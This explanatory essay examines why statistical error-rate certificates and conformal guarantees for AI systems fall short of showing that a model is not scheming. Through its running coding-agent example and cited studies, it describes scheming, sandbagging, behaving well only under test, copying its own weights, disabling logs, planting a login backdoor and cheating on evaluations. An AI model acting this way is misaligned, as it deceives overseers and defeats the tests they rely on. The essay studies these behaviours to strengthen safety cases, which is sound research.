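# From error-rate certificates to claims that an AI model lacks a dangerous disposition

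## Error-rate certificates, dispositions and safety cases

An error-rate certificate is a statement, with a given level of confidence, that an AI system fails on at most a certain share of inputs from a specified source. Suppose a company has built an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own by running commands and using software tools, and wants to use it on internal code. Its testers first define what counts as a violation, such as deleting files unrelated to the task or switching off a log. They build a large stock of realistic tasks, draw 3,000 of them independently and at random, and run the agent on each one. If they find no violations, they can state with 95% confidence that the agent's violation rate on tasks of this kind is at most about 0.1%, because an agent with a higher rate would complete 3,000 such tasks without a violation less than 5% of the time.

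A developer then summarises the results for the people who must approve the release, and the summary includes the sentence "the model is not scheming". Scheming means, roughly, working in secret towards goals that the developers did not intend. The figure of 0.1% does not establish that sentence, though a reader who has just seen the figure will easily assume it does. The figure is a frequency over a population of tasks, while the sentence is about what the model would do in circumstances that no tester may ever have set up, such as an afternoon of unmonitored access to the servers that hold a copy of the model itself. A scheming agent might have followed the rules in all 3,000 tasks because it had nothing to gain from breaking them. A higher error rate would not establish scheming either, since a careless agent might break the rules in one task out of fifty without scheming in any of them.

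### What the number is about

The input distribution of a test is the source of its cases and the probability of each kind of case. Here it is the stock of tasks and the random draw. The confidence level describes the testers' method. If a team used this method on many agents, it would state too low a bound for at most about 5% of them. The chance that this particular agent lies within the bound need not be 95%, because it also depends on how common bad agents were to begin with.

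Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a company laboratory, warns against treating a violation rate as a property of the model alone. The rate that testers observe also depends on how they try to bring out the bad behaviour, the rule they use to score it, the threat they have in mind and how they sample. Changing any of these four changes the rate, even though the model stays the same. If the testers in the example had counted an unrequested change to a configuration file as a violation, the same agent might have had forty violations.

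### Dispositions

A disposition is what a thing would do in given circumstances, whether or not those circumstances ever arise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) opens with the stock example of a glass that would shatter if someone struck it. The glass is fragile even if it never breaks, which makes dispositions hard to establish from records of behaviour. *Teleological Dispositions* describes a vase that would have broken if struck but ends up in a furnace first, so there is never a breakage to show that it was fragile.

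On the simplest account, an object is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M were C to occur. A disposition claim therefore needs to specify both a behaviour and the circumstances, and "the model is not scheming" specifies neither.

Philosophers have found counterexamples to the simple account, and two of them bear on testing. A fragile glass in good packing material does not break when struck, although most people would still call it fragile. A live electrical wire can be attached to a device that senses when a conductor is about to touch it and makes the wire dead before contact. Every inspector who touches the wire finds no current, even though it is live between inspections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also records that some philosophers deny that these cases refute the account. They hold that the packed glass is not disposed to break when struck,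 only when struck without its packing. On either view, testing can hide or remove the property an inspector is looking for.

An agent's record can fail to reveal its disposition even without a trick wire or any deception by the agent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place during training, and when the researchers moved it, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. "Go to the coin" and "go to that spot" are different dispositions, but they produce the same behaviour in the training levels, so another 3,000 runs on those levels would not have told them apart.

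### Capability and propensity

Claims about what a model would do concern either its capabilities or its propensities, and the two need different evidence. A capability is what the model can do, and how well, under given conditions, while a propensity is what it tends to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that assigns staff to tasks. The system may be able to find the most productive allocation but still fail to because it favours one sex or age group, and making it more capable would not correct this.

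Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also express the difference between ability and propensity mathematically. The usual model of ability, which comes from educational testing, gives the chance of success on a task as σ(a(θ − b)). Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the task's difficulty, a sets how sharply the chance changes around that difficulty, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Higher ability always raises the chance of success. Too much or too little of a propensity can do damage, so they multiply two such curves, σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ)), and rescale the product so that it peaks at 1. Success is then likely only when θ, which now stands for the propensity, lies between a lower limit l and an upper limit u that are specific to each task.

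Romero-Alvarado and colleagues object to the common practice of reporting a propensity as a single rate, because the rate depends on the mix of situations in the test. For example, a system that prefers red might have to choose whichever of two pots holds more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red produces the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200 instead, only a strong preference does. A system with a moderate preference would therefore make many errors on a test made up of the first kind of choice and none on a test made up of the second.

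Their results are encouraging but limited. Propensities they estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on held-out tasks. But they studied traits such as colour preference, appetite for risk and introversion, and had themselves steered the models in one direction or the other. A model would have little reason to conceal any of these traits.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions for humans to lose control of an AI system, the harm that worries safety researchers most. The system must be able to undermine control, have a propensity to do so, and be deployed where it has the necessary access. The certificate in the running example does not distinguish between these conditions. An agent may have completed 3,000 tasks without a violation because it could not commit one, was not inclined to, or had no opportunity.

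### Scheming and sandbagging

Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, define scheming as an AI system "covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals". *Misaligned* means the system's objectives differ from those its developers intended. *Covertly* means it conceals its objectives and capabilities from the people overseeing it, so an agent that openly refuses an order is not scheming. *Strategically* means it follows a plan of several steps, so a single odd outburst does not count. Earlier writers had mostly used "scheming" for something a model might do during training. Balesni and colleagues extend it to the system's whole lifetime, including plans it first forms partway through a task.

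Scheming differs from most faults that engineers test for because it requires concealment. A scheming model may behave perfectly when it judges that someone is watching, and act on its own goals when the risk of detection is low. One would therefore expect good behaviour under observation both from a model with no such goals and from a competent schemer.

A model sandbags when it performs below its ability on a capability test. It might do this to avoid further scrutiny or restrictions, and in some experiments models have scored lower than usual after researchers told them that a high score would lead to limits on their deployment, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The term also covers simpler cases, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) distinguishes strategic underperformance, which serves some further goal, from underperformance that merely depends on a condition.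 In that study, one team trained models to do badly unless a password appeared in the prompt. To count as sandbagging, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one task, and the difference had to be statistically significant. The study acknowledges that such a model is an imperfect stand-in for a strategic sandbagger, because it has no further goal, but it would still mislead anyone who tested it without the password.

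### Safety cases, and why they need claims about dispositions

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It has a main claim at the top, smaller claims that together are supposed to establish it, and evidence under each. As Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, recount, such arguments have a history in safety-critical industries, and their use for the most advanced AI systems is recent. For scheming, Balesni and colleagues suggest organising the argument around a product of three probabilities:

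P(the AI can scheme) × P(it will scheme, if it can) × P(it causes an unacceptable outcome, if it schemes).

Balesni and colleagues use the product to show where a developer could argue for safety, and do not expect anyone to fill in reliable numbers. A developer can argue that the model lacks the ability to scheme, that its scheming could do no serious harm, or that monitoring and other controls would stop it if it tried. For the middle factor, propensity, they offer only supporting arguments, because they consider the science too young for a safety case to rest mainly on it. The developer who wrote "the model is not scheming" made a claim about propensity, but the violation rate of 0.1% is not an estimate of any of the three factors.

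Google DeepMind took the first route in its 2025 safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), a review by a team of six working about a day a week for three months, describes the argument. DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm covertly, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness. Situational awareness is the ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, such as the fact that it is being tested. DeepMind claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities and offered test results on substitute tasks as evidence. The reviewers credit this approach with avoiding the harder problem of proving that the model has the right goals. The claim is still about a disposition, because it concerns what the model would manage to do if it tried.

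Although a safety case for a brake or a valve might rest on a low error rate alone, one for an AI model should not, partly because an error rate counts violations without weighing their severity. An agent that does a million tasks a year could commit a thousand violations and stay within its certified rate, whether all of them were misplaced files or 999 were misplaced files and one was the theft of the model's own weights, the learned numbers that make it up. Balesni and colleagues point out that a short run of actions might be enough for a catastrophe.

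Ordinary software has already produced cases like this, and the reviewers of DeepMind's argument cite two. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows machines, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed erroneous code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. The second example is weaker because the loss falls below the reviewers' own financial threshold for severe harm, $1 billion. In either case, a long record of uneventful updates would have given little reason for confidence. Both were also accidents that involved no concealment, and the reviewers use them against DeepMind's premise that severe harm requires great stealth. They also illustrate that a model that is not scheming may still be unsafe.

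People also use a system on inputs unlike the ones in the test. Kaur compared two widely used sets of harmful test prompts, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real requests from chatbot users. On one measure of word overlap, the test prompts scored 0.18 against each other and 0.057 against the real requests. A second measure, based on meaning, gave nearly the same gap. The comparison covers only ordinary use, so it doesn't show how closely the test prompts resemble real attacks, which is what their designers were aiming for. Regardless of these measurements, a system could pass a test cleanly and still cause harm almost constantly in use, if the harm occurs only on a kind of input that is very rare in the test and very common in actual use. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% doesn't fix this, because the confidence applies only to the test distribution.

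A true claim about a disposition does not have this weakness if it covers enough circumstances. It applies to tasks outside the test sample and to the one situation in a million that matters, which is why writers of safety cases make such claims. The running example so far has only the certificate. To get from it to "the model is not scheming", a developer needs five linking premises: scoring (the testers' rule catches the violations that occur), reach (the tasks included the trigger situations, where a dangerous disposition would show), constancy (the model behaves in use as it does under test), full effort (the model did not hold back its abilities) and stability (the model and its use have not changed since the test).

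## Working out what a certificate bounds, and for which system

The linking premises start from the certificate, so how much they have to add depends on what the certificate establishes by itself. Statisticians can derive a certificate by several methods, which differ in what they treat as random. Some of these methods certify a filter with a model inside it rather than the model itself.

### Counting failures

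Suppose the coding agent in the running example breaks the rules on a share p of the tasks in the testers' stock. It completes one randomly drawn task without a violation with probability 1 − p, and n independently drawn tasks with probability (1 − p)^n. The upper bound at 95% confidence is the value of p at which a clean run of n tasks would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

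The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so for large n the bound is about 3/n. With 3,000 tasks the bound is 0.0998%, which the example rounds to 0.1%. With 300 tasks it would be about 1%, and a bound of one in a million would require about three million clean tasks.

The draw of tasks is random here, and so are the agent's choices, since a language model picks each next word by chance from a range of candidates. The agent's true rate p is fixed but unknown, and the scoring rule and the stock of tasks are also fixed.

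When testers do find failures, they can extend the same reasoning with Clopper and Pearson's 1934 method, which gives the highest p at which a result this good or better would still have had a 5% chance. One violation in 3,000 tasks gives an upper bound of about 0.16%. Forty violations, which the example's agent might have had under a stricter scoring rule, give about 1.7%.

Published certificates often use a two-sided version, which divides the permitted chance of error between a lower and an upper limit. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives the upper limit for zero failures as 1 − (α/2)^(1/n), where α is the permitted chance of error and n is the number of tasks. For 3,000 tasks without a failure, this limit is 0.12% instead of the one-sided 0.10%, so anyone comparing two certificates needs to know which version each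 uses.

Nazeri and colleagues also certify something narrower than the running example does. They bound the probability of a harmful response to a single fixed prompt, so only the model's sampling is random. A certificate obtained at one temperature does not cover another. Temperature is a setting that controls how often the model picks a less probable word, and operators can change it in seconds. In one of their experiments, the same model and prompt produced no harmful responses at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0.

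Some testers remove randomness by making the model always pick its most probable next word, which is called greedy decoding. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) argues that this systematically underestimates risk when the deployed model samples its words. If a sampled response to a prompt is harmful with probability q, then at least one of k responses is harmful with probability 1 − (1 − q)^k. For q = 1% and k = 100, that is 63%, even if the greedy response is harmless. In the paper's results, the more heavily safety-trained models gave harmful greedy responses to few prompts, and most of their remaining risk came from prompts whose greedy response was harmless.

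The first formula also assumes that the tasks are independent, but a stock of 3,000 may consist of 30 templates with 100 variants each. If the agent treats all variants of a template alike, the testers have in effect run 30 trials, and the bound is 9.5%. A further assumption is that the company made only one attempt. An agent with a true rate of exactly 0.1% has a 5% chance of a clean run. If the company makes a trivial change after each failed run and draws fresh tasks, the chance of at least one clean run in ten attempts is 40%, and the resulting certificate would look the same as one from a single attempt.

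Lower bounds are easier to make certain than upper bounds. A language model assigns a probability to each word it might produce next, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its words. Nazeri and colleagues search for harmful responses and add up their probabilities. However they search, the total cannot exceed the true probability of harm, so this lower bound needs no confidence level. For an equally certain upper bound, they would have to account for nearly all the responses the model could give, and the number of possible responses grows exponentially with their length.

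### A certificate for conversations

In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) applied the Clopper-Pearson method to whole conversations. They used 68 scenarios, 28 on chemical and biological harm and 40 on cybercrime, in which a questioner tries to obtain a particular piece of dangerous information. For each scenario, they assembled 100 related questions and defined four random procedures for combining them into conversations. One procedure picks questions at random and sometimes adds text meant to defeat the model's safeguards, while another chooses the next question based on whether the model refused the last one. They sampled 50 conversations for each combination of scenario and procedure, and a second language model, GPT-4o, judged whether any reply had revealed the dangerous information.

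Each certificate therefore covers one model, one scenario and one procedure. Wang and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025 and reported the median 95% interval for each procedure. The lowest ran from 0 to 7.1%, for Amazon's Nova Premier on cybercrime, and the highest from 72.1% to 93.5%, for DeepSeek-R1. The two-sided formula gives an upper limit of 7.1% for zero failures in 50 trials, so even the best results in the study are compatible with a harmful reply in one conversation out of fourteen. To lower the upper limit to 0.1%, Wang and colleagues would have needed about 3,700 conversations, all without a harmful reply, for every scenario and procedure.

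The results also depend heavily on the procedure. Claude Sonnet 4's median interval on cybercrime was 2.8% to 20.5% under one procedure and 19.5% to 46.7% under two others. But on chemical and biological scenarios, it was 0.1% to 10.6% under all four procedures.

A certificate of this kind still improves on running a fixed list of test questions. Wang and colleagues produced 160 cybercrime certificates per model. For Claude Sonnet 4, the lower limit in 95 of them was more than five percentage points above the share of single questions that drew a harmful answer, though the researchers caution that the two figures are not directly comparable. When the baseline was fixed sequences of questions instead, 16 certificates exceeded it by that margin.

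They present the method as bounding risk across the whole space of possible conversations. That space contains up to ten billion sequences if a conversation has five questions from a pool of 100. If all were equally likely, an upper limit of 7.1% would allow about 700 million harmful ones and would not identify them. A smaller problem is that the 95% confidence applies to each interval but not to their median. Each model has 272 certificates across the two domains, each with a 5% chance of missing the true rate, so up to about 14 misses per model would be unsurprising.

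### Coverage on average

Conformal prediction has a different aim. Suppose the same company has an assistant that reads bug reports and names the software component at fault. It is often wrong, so the developers add a wrapper, a small program that turns the assistant's output into a list of candidate components. They want a coverage guarantee, which is a promise that the list will include the right component at least 90% of the time.

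In the version called split conformal prediction, the developers first collect n past reports with known answers, the calibration set. They score each report by how badly the assistant's prediction matched the known answer, for instance as 1 minus the probability it gave to the right component. They take the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − a)⌉-th smallest score as a threshold, where a is the miss rate they will tolerate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 1,000 reports and a = 10%, the formula gives 900.9 before rounding, so they take the 901st smallest score. For a new report, the wrapper lists every component whose score is at or below that threshold.

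The proof assumes only exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the 1,000 old reports and the new one would not change their joint distribution. The new report's true score is then equally likely to have any of the 1,001 ranks. It falls at or below the 901st calibration score with probability 901/1,001, or 90.01%, and ties can only raise this probability. The formula uses n + 1 because the 900th score would have given only 89.9%.

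This probability averages over calibration sets as well as over new reports. A single company draws one calibration set and may keep the resulting threshold for months, so its coverage over those months depends on which set it drew. When the reports are independent and no scores tie, each score's quantile in the population is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The company's coverage is the 901st smallest of 1,000 such quantiles, so it follows a Beta(901, 100) distribution. Its mean is 90.01%, but one calibration set in twenty gives coverage below about 88.4%. With only 100 calibration reports, one set in twenty gives coverage below about 85%.

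A coverage guarantee also differs from a bound on an error rate, though even specialists can confuse the two. Zhang and Kang, in *Certifying LLM Agent Risks in Diverse Scenarios*, score each of an agent's outputs for safety, take the conformal threshold of those scores and present it as a bound on the agent's average risk. Suppose the score is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and the tolerated miss rate is 5%. If 2% of outputs are violations, the threshold is 0. The next output will score 0 with at least 95% probability, but the agent's average risk is 2%, which exceeds the supposed bound of 0. If 8% are violations, the threshold is 1, which is an upper bound on the average risk of any agent.

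### Limiting an average loss

Conformal risk control extends the method to losses that vary in size, and to wrappers that withhold an output instead of lengthening a list. The developers define a loss between 0 and some maximum B, and a threshold that makes the wrapper more cautious as they tighten it, so that the loss can only fall. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *Conformal Arbitrage*, give the rule as choosing the least cautious threshold for which

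n/(n + 1) · R̂ + B/(n + 1) ≤ a,

where R̂ is the average loss on the calibration cases and a is the target. The left side is what the average loss over n + 1 cases would be if the new case turned out as badly as possible. Under exchangeability the new case is no worse in expectation than the others, so its expected loss is at most a.

Even with a perfect calibration record, the term B/(n + 1) remains in the bound. With 1,000 cases and B = 1, this term is 1/1,001, so the developers cannot certify any target below about 0.1%. Counting failures gives a bound of about 0.3% at 95% confidence from 1,000 cases with no failures. The conformal bound is about a third of that only because it averages over possible calibration sets and makes no allowance for an unlucky one.

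Overman and Bayati use the rule to decide when one model should hand a case to a more cautious one. Their abstract calls the result a guarantee on the long-run frequency of undesirable events, but the theorem they rely on limits the expected loss averaged over calibration sets. A company with an unlucky calibration set could therefore exceed its limit for as long as it kept the threshold.

Chen and Li (2026), in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*, applied the guarantee to language models solving mathematics problems under a strict limit on output length. Their wrapper looks at the least probable tenth of the words in an answer, according to the model's own probabilities, and withholds the answer if those words are too improbable on average. When the calibration set is too small for the target, it withholds every answer. On one benchmark, with a target of 6.5%, the wrapper reduced wrong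 submissions from 30.3% to 5.8% of problems. On another, the rate was 7.1%, slightly over the target. Chance could explain a miss of that size in 500 test problems, and the guarantee permits it anyway because it holds only on average.

The 5.8% is a share of all problems, including those on which the system submitted nothing, as Chen and Li state. Correct submissions exceeded wrong ones by 10.8 percentage points, so the system must have answered about 22% of the problems, and roughly a quarter of its answers were wrong. A user who took the certified limit of 6.5% as the chance that a given answer is wrong would badly overestimate the answer's reliability.

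### Guarantees that hold for most calibration sets

A company that calibrates once has reason to want a guarantee that holds for the calibration set it drew. "Probably approximately correct" (PAC) bounds come close to this. Under such a bound, the true risk at the chosen threshold is at most a, with probability at least 1 − d over the calibration data. The bounds from counting failures are also PAC bounds, with d = 5%.

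For any loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple upper bound, the observed average loss plus √(ln(2/d)/(2n)). With 1,000 cases and d = 10%, the added margin is 3.9 percentage points, so a developer who wants to certify 10% must observe an average loss of 6.1% or less. The margin is wide because it allows for the largest possible variance in the losses. An empirical Bernstein bound uses the measured variance instead, which narrows the margin when nearly all cases are error-free. The table applies these methods to 1,000 cases with no errors.

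| Method | Upper bound from 1,000 clean cases | Role of the calibration draw |
|---|---|---|
| Exact count of failures | 0.23% | Bound fails for at most 10% of draws |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.70% | Bound fails for at most 10% of draws |
| Hoeffding | 3.9% | Bound fails for at most 10% of draws |
| Conformal risk control | 0.10% | Averaged over draws |

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) compared three such methods on tasks like extracting names from text and answering factual questions. The third works like a series of bets against the claim that the true risk is above the target. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money, gains a little on each good case and loses much more on each bad one. If the claim were true, the bets would be no better than fair, and the gambler's chance of ever reaching ten units would be at most one in ten. If the gambler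 reaches ten units, the developer can reject the claim with 90% confidence.

Of the 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target with targets of 20% or below, Hoeffding's inequality certified 51, the Bernstein bound 72 and the betting method 80. Over five random divisions of the data, each method had one violation among several hundred certified combinations, far fewer than the 10% it allowed for. Trying many thresholds and keeping the most convenient one would repeat the mistake of retesting until a run comes out clean, so Kotte's procedure starts at the strictest threshold, relaxes it step by step and stops at the first failure.

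Kotte calls all of this conformal risk control, but Kotte's guarantee holds with probability 1 − d, while Overman and Bayati's holds on average. Kotte's guarantee also limits the error rate among released outputs, while Chen and Li's limits wrong answers as a share of all problems. A reader who sees only "conformal risk control" and a percentage cannot tell which of these guarantees the developer has shown.

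### The same guarantee for any model

The conformal derivations used no facts about the model. The proof for the bug-report assistant used the ranks of 1,001 scores but no information about where the scores came from. Chen and Li note that their guarantee holds regardless of how accurate the solver is. These methods are attractive largely because a developer can apply them to a model that nobody understands. For the same reason, nobody can infer from a valid guarantee what kind of model is inside the wrapper.

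Suppose the company replaces its assistant with a scheming model, which plans to misdirect reports about one security flaw when it gets an opportunity. If the developers recalibrate, and the model treats the calibration reports as it treats later ones, the list still includes the right component at least 90% of the time, and the misdirected reports fall within the permitted 10%. If the model behaved differently during calibration, exchangeability would fail and so would the guarantee. The calibration data cannot establish that the model behaves the same way afterward, which is the constancy premise.

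A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. When the assumptions hold, a correctly run procedure produces a valid 90% guarantee whether the model is scheming or honest. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so someone who thought there was a 5% chance of scheming before reading the certificate should still think so afterwards.

The threshold and the length of the lists do indicate how good the model is at sorting bug reports. If the company has 20 components and the assistant guesses at random, the wrapper has to list about 18 of them to reach 90% coverage. With a good assistant, it might need to list only one or two. But short lists aren't evidence that the model isn't scheming, because a capable schemer's lists would also be short.

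The 0.1% for the coding agent, by contrast, is evidence about the agent itself, because the testers ran it without a wrapper. An agent that often broke the rules on the test tasks would almost certainly not have received that figure. However, the figure is evidence only about the agent's conduct on tasks like those in the stock. If the testers had run the agent with a monitor that blocked forbidden commands, the 0.1% would apply to the agent and monitor together, and would no longer apply once someone switched the monitor off.

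*Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs* (Emde, Paren and colleagues, 2025) shows how much of a guarantee can come from the wrapper alone. The method is meant to keep a chatbot on topic even when users try to trick it. A large model proposes a response, and a small guide model, trained only with on-topic text, assigns a probability to the same response without seeing the prompt. The wrapper releases the response only if the large model's probability is at most 2^(kN) times the guide's, where N is the length of the response and k is a setting. Otherwise it tries again, up to T times, and then declines to answer.

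On a single try, the wrapper can release a response y only when the large model's probability for it is at most 2^(kN) · G(y), where G(y) is the guide's probability. With T tries, the chance of releasing y is therefore at most

2^(kN) · T · G(y).

Neither the prompt nor the large model appears in this expression. If the guide gives an off-topic response of ten words a probability of 0.01 per word, and k and T are both 1, the bound is about 10⁻¹⁷ for every possible prompt. This is much stronger than a bound on the average over test prompts, because it holds wherever the prompts come from. But the bound would be the same if the company replaced the large model with a scheming one.

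The guarantee has limits even for the wrapped system. It bounds the probability of each off-topic response separately, and there are too many possible off-topic responses for Emde and colleagues to compute a total over all of them, so they report the worst case over a finite sample of off-topic texts. A harmful answer that stays on topic can also pass the filter. The filter also rejects some text it should accept. In their experiments, they set it so that it wrongly rejected 10% of on-topic text.

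### The price in withheld answers

A wrapper that withholds answers can meet almost any target by withholding nearly everything, so the share it withholds matters as much as the error rate it achieves. Kotte works out the smallest share that could be enough. Let m be the base risk, the average loss if the wrapper released everything, let a be the target for released outputs and let M be the largest loss any one output can cause. If the wrapper releases a share p of outputs, the released ones contribute at most a · p to the base risk and the withheld ones at most M · (1 − p). Therefore

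m ≤ a · p + M · (1 − p),

and rearranging shows that the withheld share, 1 − p, is at least (m − a)/(M − a).

With a base risk of 20%, a target of 5% and M = 1, the wrapper must withhold at least 0.15/0.95, or 15.8%, of outputs. For example, if 200 of 1,000 outputs are wrong and the wrapper withholds 158 of those, 842 outputs remain with 42 errors, just under 5%. No real score sorts outputs this perfectly, and withholding at random would leave the error rate at 20%. If no single output could cause a loss above 0.5, the minimum would rise to a third, because each withheld output would remove less of the total loss.

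The floor on abstention depends on the model's base risk, and it was often high on Kotte's data. For extracting names from news articles with a target error rate of 10%, the floor fell from 35.6% for a model with 3 billion parameters to 15.6% for one with 72 billion. On a set of questions that people had typed into Google, even the largest model was wrong 70% of the time, so any wrapper would have had to withhold at least two thirds of its answers. A certificate that gives the 10% target without the abstention rate therefore omits the information about the model.

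### When later cases differ from the test

All of these derivations require later cases to come from the same source as the test cases, or at least to be exchangeable with them. Kotte tested what happens when this requirement fails by calibrating wrappers on one dataset and using them on another. Some transfers went from news articles to social media posts or Wikipedia, and others from trivia questions to the Google questions. The error rate among released outputs exceeded the 10% target in 14 of the 16 transfers, and in the other two the wrapper released almost nothing.

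An adaptive method, which adjusts the threshold after seeing how each released output turned out, also failed in 14 of the 16 transfers at all seven step sizes Kotte tried. It did much better when Kotte split datasets by their original order to imitate gradual drift, missing the target in 1 of 25 cases, compared with 15 for a fixed threshold. The transfers were harder because the base risk on the new data was between 40% and 84%, so any wrapper that met the target would have had to withhold between a third and four fifths of its outputs.

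A third method, a monitor that releases outputs only while it can certify them, had no violations in the 16 transfers. But the monitor receives the right answer for every case, including those it withholds, which in many settings would require people to check everything. Kotte reports that it released 65% to 97% of outputs, though this was on different, easier data where the target was achievable. Kotte also proves that a method that receives results only for the outputs it releases cannot guarantee the target under arbitrary change unless it releases nothing.

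Many theoretical results extend a risk bound from one distribution to another, but *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) says they "often hide non-verifiable terms". For example, if the distribution of tasks in use differs from the test distribution in at most a share t of its probability, the error rate can rise by at most t. With t = 5%, a certified bound of 0.1% becomes 5.1%. The theorem is correct, but applying it requires a value for t, and testers have no good way to measure t for free-form requests that users have not yet written.

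### When another model does the grading

In most large tests nobody reads all the outputs. A second model grades them, as GPT-4o did for Wang and colleagues, so the certificate bounds only the rate of violations that this judge detects. Suppose the judge detects a share s of the real violations. A run of 3,000 tasks with no flagged violations bounds the rate of detected violations at 0.1%, so the true rate could be as high as 0.1% divided by s. That is 0.2% if the judge detects half of the violations, and 10% for a kind of violation that it detects only one time in a hundred. A judge may perform well overall and still miss nearly all violations of one kind, and a test with no flagged violations provides no examples that would reveal this.

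Learned judges can cause problems beyond a fixed miss rate. *Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI* examines methods that train a system under statistical constraints, and warns that learned judges and inferred feedback can introduce dependencies that break the proof's assumptions, so a system may appear certified while it violates its constraints. This might happen if a company uses the same judge in training and testing. The agent will have learned to produce whatever the judge accepts, including things it accepts by mistake, so the judge's errors will no longer be scattered at random among the agent's outputs. A companion abstract, *Towards Statistical Verification of Fairness in Agentic Alignment*, raises the same concern about the difference between proxy feedback and the truth.

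*Towards Statistical Verification for Trustworthy AI* also derives conditions under which a valid certificate is still possible. The most direct remedy is to have people grade a random sample of the runs, regardless of the judge's verdicts. If they read 300 runs and find no violation, the bound is 1%, which is ten times the developer's original figure. This assumes that they would have recognised a violation.

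## Stating the disposition claim and the premises it needs

Someone has to specify a behaviour and the circumstances that bring it out before a certificate can bear on the claim "the model is not scheming". Everyday words such as "fragile" also leave both unstated. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher David Lewis handled such words in two steps. He first translated the word into a behaviour and the circumstances that bring it out, then asked what it takes to have that disposition.

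### Rewriting "the model is not scheming"

A checkable translation has the form: in circumstances C, with opportunity O, the model would not do X. For the company's coding agent, one such claim might be:

- C: the agent is working on an internal coding task and has seen no sign that anyone will review its commands.
- O: it holds a password for the server that stores its own weights.
- X: it copies the weights elsewhere, starts to copy them, or switches off the log that would record the copying.

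"Would not" also needs a number, because a language model picks its words by chance. The developer might claim that the agent would do X in at most 1% of such situations. Whether 1% is low enough depends on how harmful X is.

A tester must be able to recognise the circumstances without knowing how the agent behaved. Some philosophers define a fragile glass as one that would break if struck under standard conditions. Critics reply that if the standard conditions are simply those in which the glass breaks, the definition says only that the glass would break in the conditions in which it breaks. The claim "The agent does not copy its weights in normal operation" is just as empty if the developer would count any operation in which the agent copied them as abnormal.

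One conditional also covers only a small part of what people mean by scheming. Most philosophers accept that a disposition like fragility has several triggers, since a fragile thing may break when someone strikes, twists or shakes it. A scheming model might copy its weights, sabotage research on its own safety or hide an ability from testers, and each of these needs its own C, O and X. A developer with evidence for three conditionals should claim only those three.

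Translating scheming into doing X leaves out the motive. An agent that copies its weights because it misread an instruction about backups has done X without scheming. This doesn't weaken a claim of absence, because an agent that never does X never does it for a bad reason. But the motive matters once testers have seen the agent do X.

### The argument in steps

To get from the certified 0.1% to the claim that the agent would do X in at most 1% of these situations, the developer could argue as follows.

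1. On tasks from the testers' stock, the agent commits recorded violations at a rate of at most 0.1%. (This is the certificate.)
2. Whenever the agent does X in a test, the testers record a violation. (Scoring.)
3. Situations of kind C with opportunity O make up at least a tenth of the stock and are typical of those the agent will meet in use. (Reach.)
4. Therefore the agent does X in at most 1% of the test situations of that kind.
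5. The agent acts in those test situations as it would in the same situations in use. (Constancy.)
6. The agent in use has the same weights, tools, memory and prompts as the agent in the test. (Stability.)
7. Therefore the agent in use would do X in at most 1% of situations of kind C with opportunity O.

Step 4 follows by arithmetic. If these situations were a tenth of the stock and the agent did X in more than 1% of them, its overall rate would exceed 0.1%. A claim that the agent *could not* do X, even if it tried, starts from a different certificate, which bounds how often the agent succeeds when testers ask it to do X. The claim also needs the premise of full effort, that the agent tried as hard as it could.

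The 95% confidence applies only to step 1. If a reader is 90% sure of each of the four premises, and their failures are independent, they should be only 66% sure that all four hold. Running another 10,000 test tasks would not change that figure.

Any of the premises can be false while the certificate remains true. Reach fails if the trigger situations make up one task in 2,000, because an agent that did X in every one of them would have a violation rate of only 0.05%. Constancy fails if an agent recognises the testers' task templates and behaves well only on those, and its certified rate could be zero. Full effort fails if a model can write a working attack program but deliberately hands in broken ones. When scoring or stability fails, the cause is often more mundane.

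### Scoring

The testers' rule in the running example counts deleted files and disabled logs as violations. Suppose that when asked to repair a login routine, the agent sometimes adds a weakness that lets in anyone with a particular user name. No file is missing and the log is still running, so the testers record no violation. The agent could do this in one task out of fifty and the certificate would still be true. Even a judge that applied the rule perfectly would record nothing, so this is a different problem from a judge overlooking violations.

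Capability tests have a similar problem. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, announced in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. For instance, an agent that reads the answer in a file the testers left accessible may get the same score as one that breaks into the system.

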